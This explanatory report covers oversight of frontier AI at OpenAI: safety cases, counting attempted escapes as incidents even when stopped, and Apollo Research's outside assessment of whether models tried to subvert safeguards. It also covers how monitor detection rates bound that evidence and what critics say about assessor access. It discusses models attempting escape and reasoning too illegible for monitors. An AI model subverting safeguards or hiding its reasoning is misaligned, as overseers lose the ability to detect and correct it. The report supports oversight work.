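thezvi also argues that an attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. The invented example shows why this matters. If one attempt in 1,000 gets out, a developer who counts only escapes discards 999 of every 1,000 pieces of evidence about how often the model tries. The number of attempts could increase tenfold before anyone noticed a change in the number of escapes.

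The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company. A safety case for training can't simply be applied to that use, because the safeguards change. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and increasingly on alignment and system-level controls once models have broader access. It now requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage.

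Requiring a safety case before training continues partly answers the objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that alignment safety cases tend to justify systems that are already built. The case can still become a formality. Raj reports that every research job that runs agents must now link to an approved safety case. Software can confirm that the link and the approval exist, but not that the argument is sound.

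Outside assessors could examine the argument itself. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November for assessments to complement its safety cases. Apollo Research will have a team of six at the company for four months to assess whether:

- training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards;
- strong tests do not draw out subversion;
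- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The evidence for the third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has attempted subversion. If monitoring would reveal an attempt 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 1%. If monitoring would reveal an attempt only 30% of the time, the probability falls to about 7%. Astra's less readable reasoning therefore weakens the evidence for the third claim, even if no monitor finds an attempt.

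Critics doubt the assessors will have enough access to test such claims properly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem able to talk to employees. Those conversations could reveal ignored alerts or doubts that a safety case leaves out. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

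The terms also let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
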